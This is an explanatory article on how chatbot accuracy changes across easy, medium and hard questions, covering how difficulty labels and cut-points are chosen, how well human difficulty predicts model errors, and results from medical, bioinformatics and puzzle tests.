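# Chatbot accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions: what rising and falling difficulty curves show

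## What a difficulty split is

A difficulty split is a chatbot's test score broken down by question difficulty. Researchers sort the questions into groups, usually easy, medium and hard, and give the share of correct answers for each group alongside the overall score. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that uses a large language model to reply to typed questions. Researchers often call the whole program a "model". Many published splits come from medicine, where schools and specialist boards keep large banks of multiple-choice questions with agreed answers.

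*Evaluating the competence of large language models in ophthalmology clinical practice* compared five chatbots in late 2024, using 375 questions drawn from a Chinese book of exam exercises. The researchers opened a new dialogue for every question so that earlier exchanges could not affect later answers. They entered a one-line instruction to select the best answer, followed by the question and then the options on separate lines.

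An item is a single test question with a fixed correct answer. A reply that matches the answer key scores 1, any other reply scores 0, and accuracy is the number of 1s divided by the number of items. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe much the same practice across most of the field, where researchers score each case and then reduce the scores to a few averages.

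Even that division requires a choice about whether to count unanswered questions. Inojosa, Ramezanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match MS Specialist Training?*, gave three systems 53 questions on multiple sclerosis. Prof. Valmed, a medical reference tool, left seven unanswered, and the researchers excluded those from its score. It ranked first, with 42 of 46 correct (91.3%). If they had counted the blanks as errors, it would have scored 42 of 53 (79.2%) and ranked last, just behind GPT-4o at 81.1%.

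Splitting a total score by difficulty requires a difficulty label for each item. Labels can come from past exam results, an editor's opinion, or something in between. Items with the same label form a bin, and accuracy within a bin is calculated the same way as for the whole test.

Take an invented example. Chatbots A and B answer the same 60 items, 20 to a bin, and each gets 42 right.

| Invented data | Easy (20 items) | Medium (20 items) | Hard (20 items) | Total (60 items) |
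|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 42 (70%) |
| Chatbot B | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) | 16 (80%) | 42 (70%) |

The two chatbots tie on total score, but the 70% doesn't show that A does best where B does worst. The tie also depends on the mix of items. With the same accuracy in each bin, A would have scored 48 and B 39 on a test of 40 easy, 10 medium and 10 hard items. On a test of 10 easy, 10 medium and 40 hard items, A would have scored 36 and B 45.

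Burnell and colleagues give a real example of this from face recognition. A system that classified faces as male or female was right 90% of the time, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A test with only light-skinned faces would have raised its score without any change to the system.

Real chatbots with tied scores can differ much less across difficulty levels than the invented pair. In *An Assessment of the Performance of Different Chatbots on Shoulder and Elbow*, Fares, Parmar and colleagues (2025) put 50 surgical questions to five chatbots, and Gemini and Microsoft's CoPilot each got 25 right. The published counts imply that Gemini got 19 easy, 4 moderate and 2 hard questions right, while CoPilot got 17, 6 and 2. The split therefore separates them by two questions, with Gemini ahead on the easy ones and CoPilot ahead on the moderate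 ones.

Outsiders can check or redo a split only if researchers publish results for each item, and few do. Burnell and colleagues cite a survey in which 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing item-level results should be the norm, and presents a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

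### The shapes a curve can take

A difficulty curve is one model's accuracy plotted against the difficulty of the questions. With three bins, it is three points and the lines between them. A falling curve drops from easy to hard, a rising one climbs, and a flat one stays about level. A non-monotone curve changes direction, forming a V or a peak.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found several of these shapes in a single ophthalmology test, reported in *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5...*. They used 300 questions from a bank that rates difficulty on four levels, and left out Level 1 because it had only four questions. All five models are now old, but the shapes are still instructive.

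| Model | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.7% | 83.5% | 80.9% | gently falling |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 68.9% | 67.5% | gently falling |
| GPT-4 | 80.4% | 65.3% | 75.8% | V |
| GPT-o3 | 74.5% | 82.2% | 74.6% | peak |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7% | 76.9% | 72.0% | peak |

Curves can also stay flat and then drop. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, accuracy stayed near 67% over the two easiest quarters of the problems, then fell to 59.4% in the third quarter and 38.1% in the hardest. Splitting the exam into only an easy half and a hard half would have shown only a decline.

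Two curves diverge when the gap between them changes with difficulty. In the invented example, A leads by 30 points on easy items, ties on medium ones and trails by 30 on hard ones, so the curves both diverge and cross. Curves can also diverge while all of them fall. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), models graded students' short answers, and all of them became less accurate as the answers became harder to grade, but at markedly different rates. On one of the two datasets, Gemma-3-12B got 16.6% right in the hardest bin, compared with 2.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

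### Why a rising curve draws attention

Most researchers expect accuracy to fall as difficulty rises, partly because of what "difficult" means. If a hard item is one that many test takers miss, then similar test takers should tend to miss it too. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) expect the same pattern for any AI system, with accuracy dropping at a higher difficulty for more capable systems. They write that a system that did well on difficult items and poorly on easy ones would "certainly be a strange specimen".

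They explain why by comparison with a pocket calculator. An ordinary calculator fails on numbers too long for its display, but people still regard it as a general tool for multiplication because it fails only when the problems exceed its capacity. People would consider a calculator that could multiply only even numbers a narrow device, however long the numbers it could handle. Failures at the hard end therefore suggest a general skill that has reached its limit, while failures scattered among the easy problems suggest that the system has specialised in something else.

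Plenty of data show the expected fall in accuracy. In *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures*, two chatbots answered 316 questions from a German medical exam. Both scored 98.9% on the easiest of five levels, but on the hardest the scores fell to 81.3% for one and 78.1% for the other. The best-known falling curve in AI comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It covers longer tasks, mostly in software, and measures difficulty by the time a human expert needs. The models of the day almost always succeeded on tasks of under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about four hours. Newer systems can handle much longer tasks before their success rate drops. METR still fits a curve of this kind to each system in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,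 but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current set of tasks.

An accuracy curve that rises with difficulty looks like a discovery. It might mean that the model has a strength that only hard questions require, such as reasoning, or that it has a weakness in the basics that the total score had hidden.

The multiple sclerosis test shows how little evidence can lead researchers to credit a chatbot with reasoning. Prof. Valmed scored 90.3% on easy questions, 90.9% on medium ones and four out of four on hard ones. Inojosa and colleagues took its numerically stronger results on medium and hard questions to suggest "strengths in structured, guideline-based reasoning", though they acknowledged that the questions were few and found no significant difference between the systems at any difficulty level. The rising curve also depends on excluding the seven questions Prof. Valmed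 left blank, four of which were medium. If these are counted as errors, the scores become 84.8%, 66.7% and 80.0%, and the curve is V-shaped.

The hole-in-the-basics reading is persuasive because people see models fail at basic tasks in everyday use. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes people who see a model add 50-digit numbers, start using it as a calculator, and then watch it fail on 3913 plus 92. Such failures are now rarer but still happen. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, and the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

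Zhang and colleagues combine the two readings to explain the peaks in their table. GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the researchers suggest that this amounts to overthinking on simple questions but helps on harder ones. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not vary how much the models reasoned, and the guess does not explain why both models' accuracy fell at Level 4.

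Researchers also make large claims from falling curves, though less often. Fares and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 68.5% on easy questions to 45.4% on moderate and 40.0% on hard ones, and inferred that chatbots perceive questions and process the literature similarly to humans. The drop is weak evidence of this similarity, because two test takers can find the same items hard for different reasons.

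### What to ask of any split

"Hard" means different things in different tests. In the multiple sclerosis and shoulder tests, a hard item is one that fewer than half of the human test takers got right. In the ophthalmology test, it is one with a high rating in the question bank, which Zhang and colleagues call "difficulty" in some places and "cognitive complexity" in others. In the economics exam, the models themselves rated the problems.

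Difficulty labels based on how people performed may also rank questions in the wrong order for models. Kelly and colleagues had four people try each of their starting questions. Models got 89% right on the questions that all four people solved and 93% on those that only three solved, so the "easier" group was, if anything, slightly harder for models. The comparison is narrow because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people solved and at least one model had failed. Over a much wider range of difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions became harder for people.

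The shape of a difficulty curve is less reliable when each bin contains few items. One answer moves a point on the curve by 5 percentage points in the invented example, which has 20 items per bin, and by 20 in the multiple sclerosis test, which has only five hard questions. A curve can therefore bend because of sampling error, meaning chance in which questions land in a bin. In *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, ChatGPT 4.0 answered 24 of 25 easy questions and 19 of 24 difficult ones correctly. This fall from 96.0% to 79.2% was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.098), even though the bins were larger than those in the invented example. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to publish far more of these breakdowns, but warn that slicing data into small pieces can produce patterns that are artefacts. They recommend using large and varied sets of items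 and, where possible, choosing in advance which features to split by.

Easy and hard items usually differ in other ways too. *Expanding Public Access to Understanding Data* describes a chatbot that turns requests about Indian policy data into calls to the right software function. Its accuracy rose with difficulty, from 90% on easy requests to 95% on hard ones with GPT-4o, and from 80% to 88.3% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The paper's explanation is that the harder requests spelled out more parameters, which gave the chatbot more information. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) raises a related problem for the curves based on task length. Long tasks differ from short ones in more than length, and a single round of results across many tasks cannot separate the effect of length from those other differences.

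Two models' curves diverge if the change in accuracy from one difficulty level to another differs between the models, which statisticians call an interaction. In the invented example, A loses 40 points between easy and hard while B gains 20, so researchers would need to test the 60-point difference between those changes. Researchers often test something else. Zhang and colleagues tested each model separately, found no significant effect of difficulty for Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5, and concluded that these newer models may be more robust to complexity than GPT-4. Yet from Level 2 to Level 4, Gemini-3-Flash lost 6.8 points and GPT-5 lost 6.5, while GPT-4 lost only 4.6. The effect for GPT-4 was significant because of the dip in the middle of its curve.

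*Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* is a better example. It compares several chatbots on 702 questions at five difficulty levels, using a statistical model that includes the interaction between chatbot and difficulty, which was weak. OpenAI's o3 fell from about 97.9% at the easiest level to about 85.7% at the hardest, but stayed at least 20 points ahead of GPT-4 at every level, so a reader could have told from the total scores which of the two did better on hard questions.

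## How questions get their difficulty labels

The most direct way to label a question's difficulty is to measure the share of people who answer it correctly. This share is called the difficulty index, even though a higher value means an easier question. Wojtas, Pak and Górski (2026) also call it an "empirical ease index" in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*. They tested five chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a Polish exam for specialists in anaesthesiology and intensive care.

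### Labels from people's answers

An index is an estimate, and it needs many examinees to be precise. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each answered by more than 300 medical students. With 300 examinees, a question that half of all candidates could answer will usually get an index between 0.44 and 0.56. With 30 examinees, the range is about 0.32 to 0.68, which is wide enough that a second group of 30 could put the same question in a different bin.

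The index also depends on who sat the exam. A question about anaesthetic doses is easy for specialists and hard for first-year students. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, note this weakness and the usual remedy, item response theory. This family of statistical models estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together from the same answers, so that a strong group of candidates does not make its questions look easy. Brazil's national high school exam, the ENEM, has official difficulty values of this kind. These values apply to other groups of students only as far as the statistical model fits.

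Question banks are an easier source of the same data, because they record how many users get each question right. *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani, 2023) used 1,956 questions from such a bank, where the average user score was 73.8%. A single sitting of an exam has far fewer questions; the Polish one has 120. But people use a bank to study, so some are beginners and others are revising, and they may look things up or have seen a question before.

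### Labels from judgement

When nobody has answered the questions yet, someone has to guess how hard they are. Teachers and other experts can do this reasonably well on average. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared experts' ratings with American pupils' results on maths word problems from a national school assessment. Across the school grades, pupils scored higher on the questions that experts had called easy than on those they had called hard. These are averages for each difficulty group, so many individual questions could still be mislabelled.

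Other researchers label questions by the kind of thinking they require. Schubert and colleagues divided their questions into lower-order and higher-order ones using Bloom's taxonomy, an education scheme that runs from remembering facts up to analysing and evaluating. People found the two kinds about equally hard, with users of the question bank averaging 73.6% on lower-order questions and 73.9% on higher-order ones. GPT-4 fell from 88.5% to 82.0%, and the older GPT-3.5 from 71.6% to 62.7%. If "higher-order" is read as "harder", the difficulty curve falls for both models but is flat for people. Difficulty and cognitive complexity are therefore different things, though Zhang and colleagues used the terms interchangeably. The sorting was also uncertain, since GPT-4 and the researchers disagreed on about 15% of a sample of 400 questions.

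Researchers can also ask a language model to rate difficulty, as in the economics exam. The ratings are poor, and newer models are not reliably better at the task. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked several models to label 217 reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 correctly labelled three of the 65 hard questions, while the older GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 43% of them. GPT-5.4 also labelled two medium questions as hard, so a hard group based on its labels would have contained only five questions, two of them medium.

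Brant and colleagues had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM questions from 1 to 10. All ten underestimated the difficulty on average. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a correlation of 0.37 with the official difficulty values, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Models predict difficulty somewhat better when they compare questions two at a time than when they rate each one directly. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked six models which of two medical questions candidates would find harder, and built a ranking from about 40 comparisons per question. The best model's ranking correlated with the real difficulty at 0.42 on the USMLE and 0.44 on an exam for physician assistants, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for its direct ratings.

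A model's difficulty ratings barely predict which questions it gets wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this with 21 models. In pairs made up of one question a model got wrong and one it got right, the model had rated the first as harder only about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Labels from counting, and from models' own answers

Some labels need neither test takers nor raters, such as the number of carries in an addition problem. Zhou and colleagues' sum, 3913 plus 92, has two. Anyone can check such a count, and a program can generate new problems at any level. But a count captures only one source of difficulty, so a 50-digit addition with no carries would be labeled easier than 3913 plus 92.

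Word count, the obvious measure for questions in prose, is a poor predictor of difficulty in medicine. Xiong and colleagues predicted difficulty from simple features such as question length, the length and number of options, and whether there was a picture. Their predictions correlated with real difficulty at 0.23 on the USMLE and 0.10 on the physician assistants' exam. They also cite an earlier study of 12,038 USMLE questions in which no single text feature had a correlation above about 0.11. This is probably because exam boards tell question writers to avoid padding, red herrings and convoluted wording, which removes most of what a program could count.

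Question length may also affect models and people differently. In the neurology test, the questions the models missed were longer on average, while question-bank users did very slightly better on longer questions. A split by length would therefore measure something about the models, but not how hard the questions are for people.

Researchers can also work out how difficult questions are from models' answers. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,000 advanced maths problems to 35 models and fitted difficulty values with item response theory. Adding five more models hardly changed the difficulty ranking.

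The researchers argue that these difficulty values are better than a plain error rate because they take into account which models solved each problem. In their example, 37% of the models solved each of two problems, but the fitted difficulties were 0.60 and 0.78. This explanation cannot be right as it stands, because they used the Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory. When every test taker answers every question, the Rasch model gives the same difficulty to any two questions with the same number of correct answers, regardless of who answered correctly. The difference probably comes from the 400 simulated test takers that the researchers added to the 35 real ones.

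Labels of this kind also become less useful as models improve. On the USMLE questions, Li, Chen and colleagues found that over 90% of their models solved about three quarters of the items, which leaves little basis for ranking those items by difficulty. And if the labels are based on answers from the same models being tested, the labeling alone can produce a pattern in the results.

### Where the cut-points fall

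A difficulty index is a continuous number, so researchers have to decide where easy ends and hard begins. Wojtas and colleagues put their cut-point at 0.5, so a hard question is one that most examinees missed. This cut-point is easy to interpret, but it produced very unequal bins, with 41 hard questions and 199 easy ones.

Schubert and colleagues ranked their neurology questions by user score and divided them into four equal groups, so "difficult" means only "harder than the rest of this bank". User scores averaged 73.8%, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. If they followed a bell curve, the hardest quarter would be the questions that fewer than about 62% of users answered correctly. A question that 60% of people got right would count as difficult in the neurology test but easy in the Polish one.

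Moving a cut-point can raise accuracy in both bins at once, even when the chatbots' answers stay the same. Suppose that 40 of the Polish questions had an index between 0.5 and 0.6, and that the chatbots answered these correctly 75% of the time. Moving the cut-point from 0.5 to 0.6 would transfer them from the easy bin to the hard one. Accuracy in the easy bin would rise from 87.4% to 90.6% because the bin would lose its hardest questions. Those questions are easier than the ones already in the hard bin, so accuracy there would also rise, from 66.3% to 70.6%.

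With three bins, the choice can reverse the direction of a curve. Here are invented results for one chatbot on 100 questions, 20 in each band of the difficulty index:

| Difficulty index | Above 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 20 | 17 | 11 | 18 | 11 | 15 |

With cut-points at 0.8 and 0.4, accuracy falls from 85% on easy questions to 72.5% on medium and 65% on hard. With cut-points at 0.6 and 0.2, it rises from 70% to 72.5% to 75%. The data in this example are deliberately uneven, but results from bands of 20 questions often are too. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the cut-points before they see any results, or by analysing the index without dividing it into bands.

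### How well human difficulty predicts model errors

Wojtas and colleagues did both kinds of analysis, and the two give very different impressions. When they split the questions at a difficulty index of 0.5, the chatbots answered 87.4% of the easy questions and 66.3% of the hard ones correctly, a gap of 21 points. They also correlated the unsplit index with the share of the five chatbots that got each question right. The correlation was 0.36 for the 120 questions of the autumn 2024 exam and 0.35 for the 120 of spring 2025.

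Squaring these figures shows that human difficulty accounts for about an eighth of the variation in rank. The chatbots did worse on the questions that doctors found hard, but the doctors' difficulty index is a poor guide to which questions a chatbot will miss. Even in the hard bin, where most examinees went wrong, two thirds of the chatbots' answers were right. The bins also pool all five chatbots, so they cannot show whether the chatbots' curves diverge.

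Some of the weakness comes from coarse scoring. With five chatbots, a question can get only six possible scores, and since 84% of all answers were correct, many questions must tie at or near the top. Xiong and colleagues had the same problem with 13 models. When they scored each answer as right or wrong, no model's results correlated with human difficulty above 0.27 on either medical exam. When they used the probability that the model gave to the correct option, the best correlations rose to 0.33 and 0.39, which are still weak.

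Li, Chen and colleagues studied subjects beyond medicine. They treated their 21 models as a class of students, used the models' answers to estimate how hard each question was for the class, and compared that with how hard it was for people.

| Exam | Questions | Correlation of model and human difficulty | Questions that over 90% of models solved | The same, among the hardest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
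| USMLE | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

Nearly all the models solved many questions that people find hard, especially in medicine, where they did almost as well on the hardest third as on the rest. The reverse was very rare. Of the third of questions that people find easiest, between 0% and 1.3% were failed by most models. This is some evidence that models in general don't have large gaps in the basics, although a single model can still fail easy questions that the others solve.

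In the neurology study, Schubert and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between average human and model performance on the four quarters of the question bank. They suggest that people and models may share the same difficulties, which seems to contradict all this, but correlations between group averages are nearly always higher than correlations between single questions.

Whether a model gets a particular question right depends partly on how hard the question is for people and partly on many other things, such as whether the topic was common in the training data. Averaging over a large group of questions mostly cancels out these other influences, leaving the trend from one difficulty group to the next.

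The Polish figures show how much grouping questions can raise a correlation. A correlation of 0.35 means that human difficulty explains about 12% of the variation between questions and leaves 88% unexplained. If the researchers had sorted all 240 questions into four groups of 60 by difficulty, averaging within each group would have divided the unexplained part by 60, to about 1.5%. Four groups keep roughly 86% of the variation in difficulty, so the explained part would have shrunk only to about 10.5%. Difficulty would then explain 10.5 parts in 12, or 88%, of the variation between group averages, which is a correlation of about 0.94 (the square root of 0.88), even though the chatbots would be no more predictable than before. The neurology groups held about 489 questions each, so a correlation of 0.84 across those groups is compatible with a weak link for single questions.

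*RIDE* gives both a per-problem and a per-level correlation for the same data. Its problems have levels on the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) scale, which rates how hard competition maths is for humans. Across individual problems, the AoPS level correlated with the models' error rate at 0.34. When Li, Xu and colleagues first averaged the models' accuracy within each level, the correlation between level and accuracy was −0.52. The sign changed only because they switched from error rate to accuracy. Averaging made the correlation stronger, as expected.

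It rose by less than one might expect from 2,000 problems. This calculation gives every level equal weight, even a level with very few problems, whose average can be far off. The published coefficients fit a ten-level scale, and they imply that the models did better on the supposedly harder level in 11 of the 45 possible pairs. Someone who picked two levels at random and called them "easy" and "hard" would have had roughly a one in four chance of finding a rising curve.

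High correlations for single questions exist, but the clearest example seems to rest on very few problems. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) compared the pass rates of AI models and students on programming exam problems and found a correlation of 0.87. Its statistics are consistent with a set of only eight problems, in which case the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 1. On several of the harder problems, the models passed far more often than the students. The paper therefore recommends using AI results to rank problems by difficulty, but advises against using them to predict how many students will pass.

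### Difficulty inside the models

How difficult humans find a question may be a poor predictor of a model's errors because the model doesn't represent that difficulty, or because it does but fails for other reasons. Two studies of models' internal activity support the second explanation. A model turns a question into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict a label such as difficulty, and then test it on questions that weren't in its training data. If the probe predicts the label well, the activations contain information about it.

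Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tried this on 60 models, with 500 questions from each of several collections. For American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems, the best probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty labels based on human results. The best correlation was 0.81 for programming contest problems, which also have human labels, but only 0.58 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with labels based on language models' results.

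The researchers conclude that models represent how hard a question is for humans better than how hard it is for models. But the two kinds of labels came from different collections of questions, so differences between the questions could explain the gap. The researchers also chose the best-performing layer and position in each model, which inflates all of these figures.

They then followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while it trained on maths problems. As its accuracy improved, the probe for human difficulty got better, and the probe for model-based difficulty got worse.

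Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, fixed the problem of mismatched collections by using the same AMC problems for both kinds of label. They trained probes on 640 problems and tested them on 2,975. One set of probes predicted how hard each problem is for humans, and the other predicted how often the model would solve it over repeated attempts. Both sets used activations from before the model began its answer. The probes for human difficulty reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, while those for the model's own success reached only 0.40 to 0.64.

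The most interesting results concern reasoning effort, meaning how much intermediate text a model may write before it answers. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three settings:

| Reasoning effort | Probe for human difficulty | Probe for the model's own success |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Human difficulty stayed just as readable while the model's own success became harder to predict. The correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty that the second probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. The model still wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A correlation of 0.45 is too high to support Lugoloobi and colleagues' claim that human difficulty no longer predicts the model's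 failures, but the decline is clear. They warn that human labels "may increasingly mischaracterise what models actually find challenging".

A much simpler program, which used only the words in each problem, also predicted human difficulty, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74. Much of what the probes pick up may therefore be a problem's topic and vocabulary, and not necessarily how hard it is.

The fall from 0.58 to 0.40 may also be partly statistical. As a model solves more problems, its success rates bunch together near the top, which makes them harder to distinguish, and the researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B only five attempts per problem. On a different group of maths tests, they used probes to predict only whether the model would solve each problem. The linear probe again got worse with more reasoning, but a more flexible one recovered most of the loss, so at least some of the information was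 still there in a form that a weighted sum could not capture.

The models were also small. The AMC comparison covered two Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and GPT-OSS-20B with about 20 billion. The largest model in the earlier study had 72 billion. All of them are well behind the leading chatbots of 2026. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on those chatbots because the companies do not give them access to the activations.

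## What the larger tests find: accuracy usually falls

In nearly all the tests large enough to show a trend, chatbot accuracy falls as questions get harder for people, although human difficulty is a poor predictor of whether a chatbot will answer any single question correctly. This holds for old models and those released in 2026, but the strongest models now lose so little accuracy that their curves can look almost flat.

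### Medical exams

*A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures of ChatGPT (GPT-5)* (Kirchberger, 2026) tested two models built for quick replies, GPT-5 Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in November 2025. It used all 316 questions from one sitting of the M2, a German medical licensing exam. The study platform AMBOSS rates each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how tens of thousands of students did on it.

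Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Instant each got 289 questions right. Both scored 98.9% at the easiest level. At the hardest, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.3% and GPT-5 Instant scored 78.1%, but that level had only 32 questions, so the gap there is one question. Kirchberger also used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) change with difficulty. Each extra level cut the odds by 42% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 48% for GPT-5 Instant. Both falls were significant (p < 0.001), but their margins of error overlap so much that the test provides no evidence that difficulty hurts one model more than the other.

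Kirchberger then gave each model's 27 missed questions to a slower model from the same company. GPT-5 Thinking got 13 right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 9. Accuracy still fell with difficulty after these corrections. The corrected totals of 95.6% and 94.3% are inflated, because the slower models were given only questions the fast ones had missed, so they could not get wrong any that the fast ones had answered correctly.

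Two larger tests divide their questions into three difficulty groups. *Comparing Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Medical Training* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used 1,079 text-only, USMLE-style questions from AMBOSS. Difficulty levels 1 and 2 counted as easy (395 questions), level 3 as intermediate (352) and levels 4 and 5 as hard (332). *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) used 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. A question was easy if at least 90% of students got it right (437 questions), moderate at 70% to 89% (223) and difficult below 70% (133).

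| Exam | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE-style | GPT-4o | 95.5% | 89.5% | 80.5% |
| USMLE-style | DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 78% | 62.5% |
| Japanese | GPT-5 | 97.5% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Japanese | Grok-4 | 98.2% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Japanese | Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 87.2% |
| Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 97.3% | 93.2% |

All six curves fall. On the USMLE-style test, GPT-4o's lead over DeepSeek-R1 also grows, from 2.5 points on easy questions to 18 on hard ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found a significant gap at each level but did not test whether it grows. A rough calculation puts the growth at 15.5 points, give or take 7.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

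On the Japanese exam, all four models did significantly worse on difficult questions than on easy ones by Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce so uneven a split. Liu and colleagues still conclude that the effect of difficulty shrinks as models improve. It does shrink in percentage points, but GPT-5 missed difficult questions at three times the rate of easy ones (7.5% against 2.5%), and Claude Opus 4.1 at seven times the rate (12.8% against 1.8%).

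On the 2025 exam alone, GPT-5's curve is nearly flat, with accuracy of 97.1% on easy questions, 95.0% on medium ones and 95.2% on difficult ones. Japan's health ministry published that exam after the models' training data ended, so GPT-5 could not have memorised it. But the exam had only 62 difficult questions, and GPT-5 missed three of them. It missed seven of 71 on the 2019 exam, and the difference between the two years could easily be chance.

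*Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* covers 702 questions from Orthobullets, a study site that labels difficulty from 1 to 5. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3, the best of the models tested in mid-2025, fell about 12 points from the easiest level to the hardest. Difficulty affected the models to a similar degree (p = 0.41, apparently from a test for interaction). The researchers compare the drop at Levels 4 and 5 to the "collapse" that Apple researchers described in reasoning models given complex puzzles. That comparison seems too strong for a model that still got six out of seven of the hardest questions right.

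When models in the same study answered wrongly, they chose the wrong option most popular with the site's users 61% of the time. Choosing at random among the three or four wrong options would have matched the users' favourite only 25% to 33% of the time. Models and people therefore seem to make some of the same mistakes, even though the correlation between their success on individual questions was only 0.24 to 0.33.

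The correlation was lowest for o3, and the researchers suggest that its advantage is on the questions users find hardest. But o3 made only about 45 errors, so its results varied little from question to question. Its correlation might have been low even if its errors had followed human difficulty fairly closely.

### Tests without answer options

A model can guess some answers correctly on a multiple-choice exam, which raises its accuracy on hard questions. Tests that require an exact answer mostly avoid this problem.

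*Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* (Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) used 104 problems from Rosalind, a website that teaches people to analyse DNA and protein data. The answers are precise numbers or sequences. Between 110 and 68,760 people had tried each problem, and the success rate on each ranged from 25% to 91%. The paper gives results for the 20 problems people found easiest and the 20 they found hardest. Subtracting these from each model's total gives its score on the other 64.

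| Model | 20 easiest | 64 in between | 20 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 (100%) | 47 (73%) | 13 (65%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 (60%) | 40 (63%) | 7 (35%) |
| GPT-4o | 11 (55%) | 32 (50%) | 6 (30%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 8 (40%) | 34 (53%) | 7 (35%) |

Rajesh and colleagues did not test for a trend. Applying Fisher's exact test to GPT-5.2's fall from 20 correct answers to 13 gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the fall is probably real. Llama-3-70B's scores on the easiest and hardest problems differ by only one question, and it does best on those of middle difficulty. The figures call for some caution because the researchers also write that every model failed four of the 20 easiest problems, which cannot be true if GPT-5.2 solved all 20.

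*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tests newer models on 200 puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. One answer is *advocaat*, which means both a lawyer and a drink similar to eggnog, and is also the surname of a football coach. Three people tried each puzzle, and the number who solved it is its difficulty label. Each model tried every puzzle six times, with the clues in a different order each time, and the table gives its average accuracy.

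| Model | Solved by all three people (57 puzzles) | By two (53) | By one (47) | By none (43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 95.3% | 93.4% | 90.4% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 87.4% | 75.8% | 63.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.9% | 68.6% | 50.0% | 31.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.8% | 41.5% | 33.3% | 21.3% |
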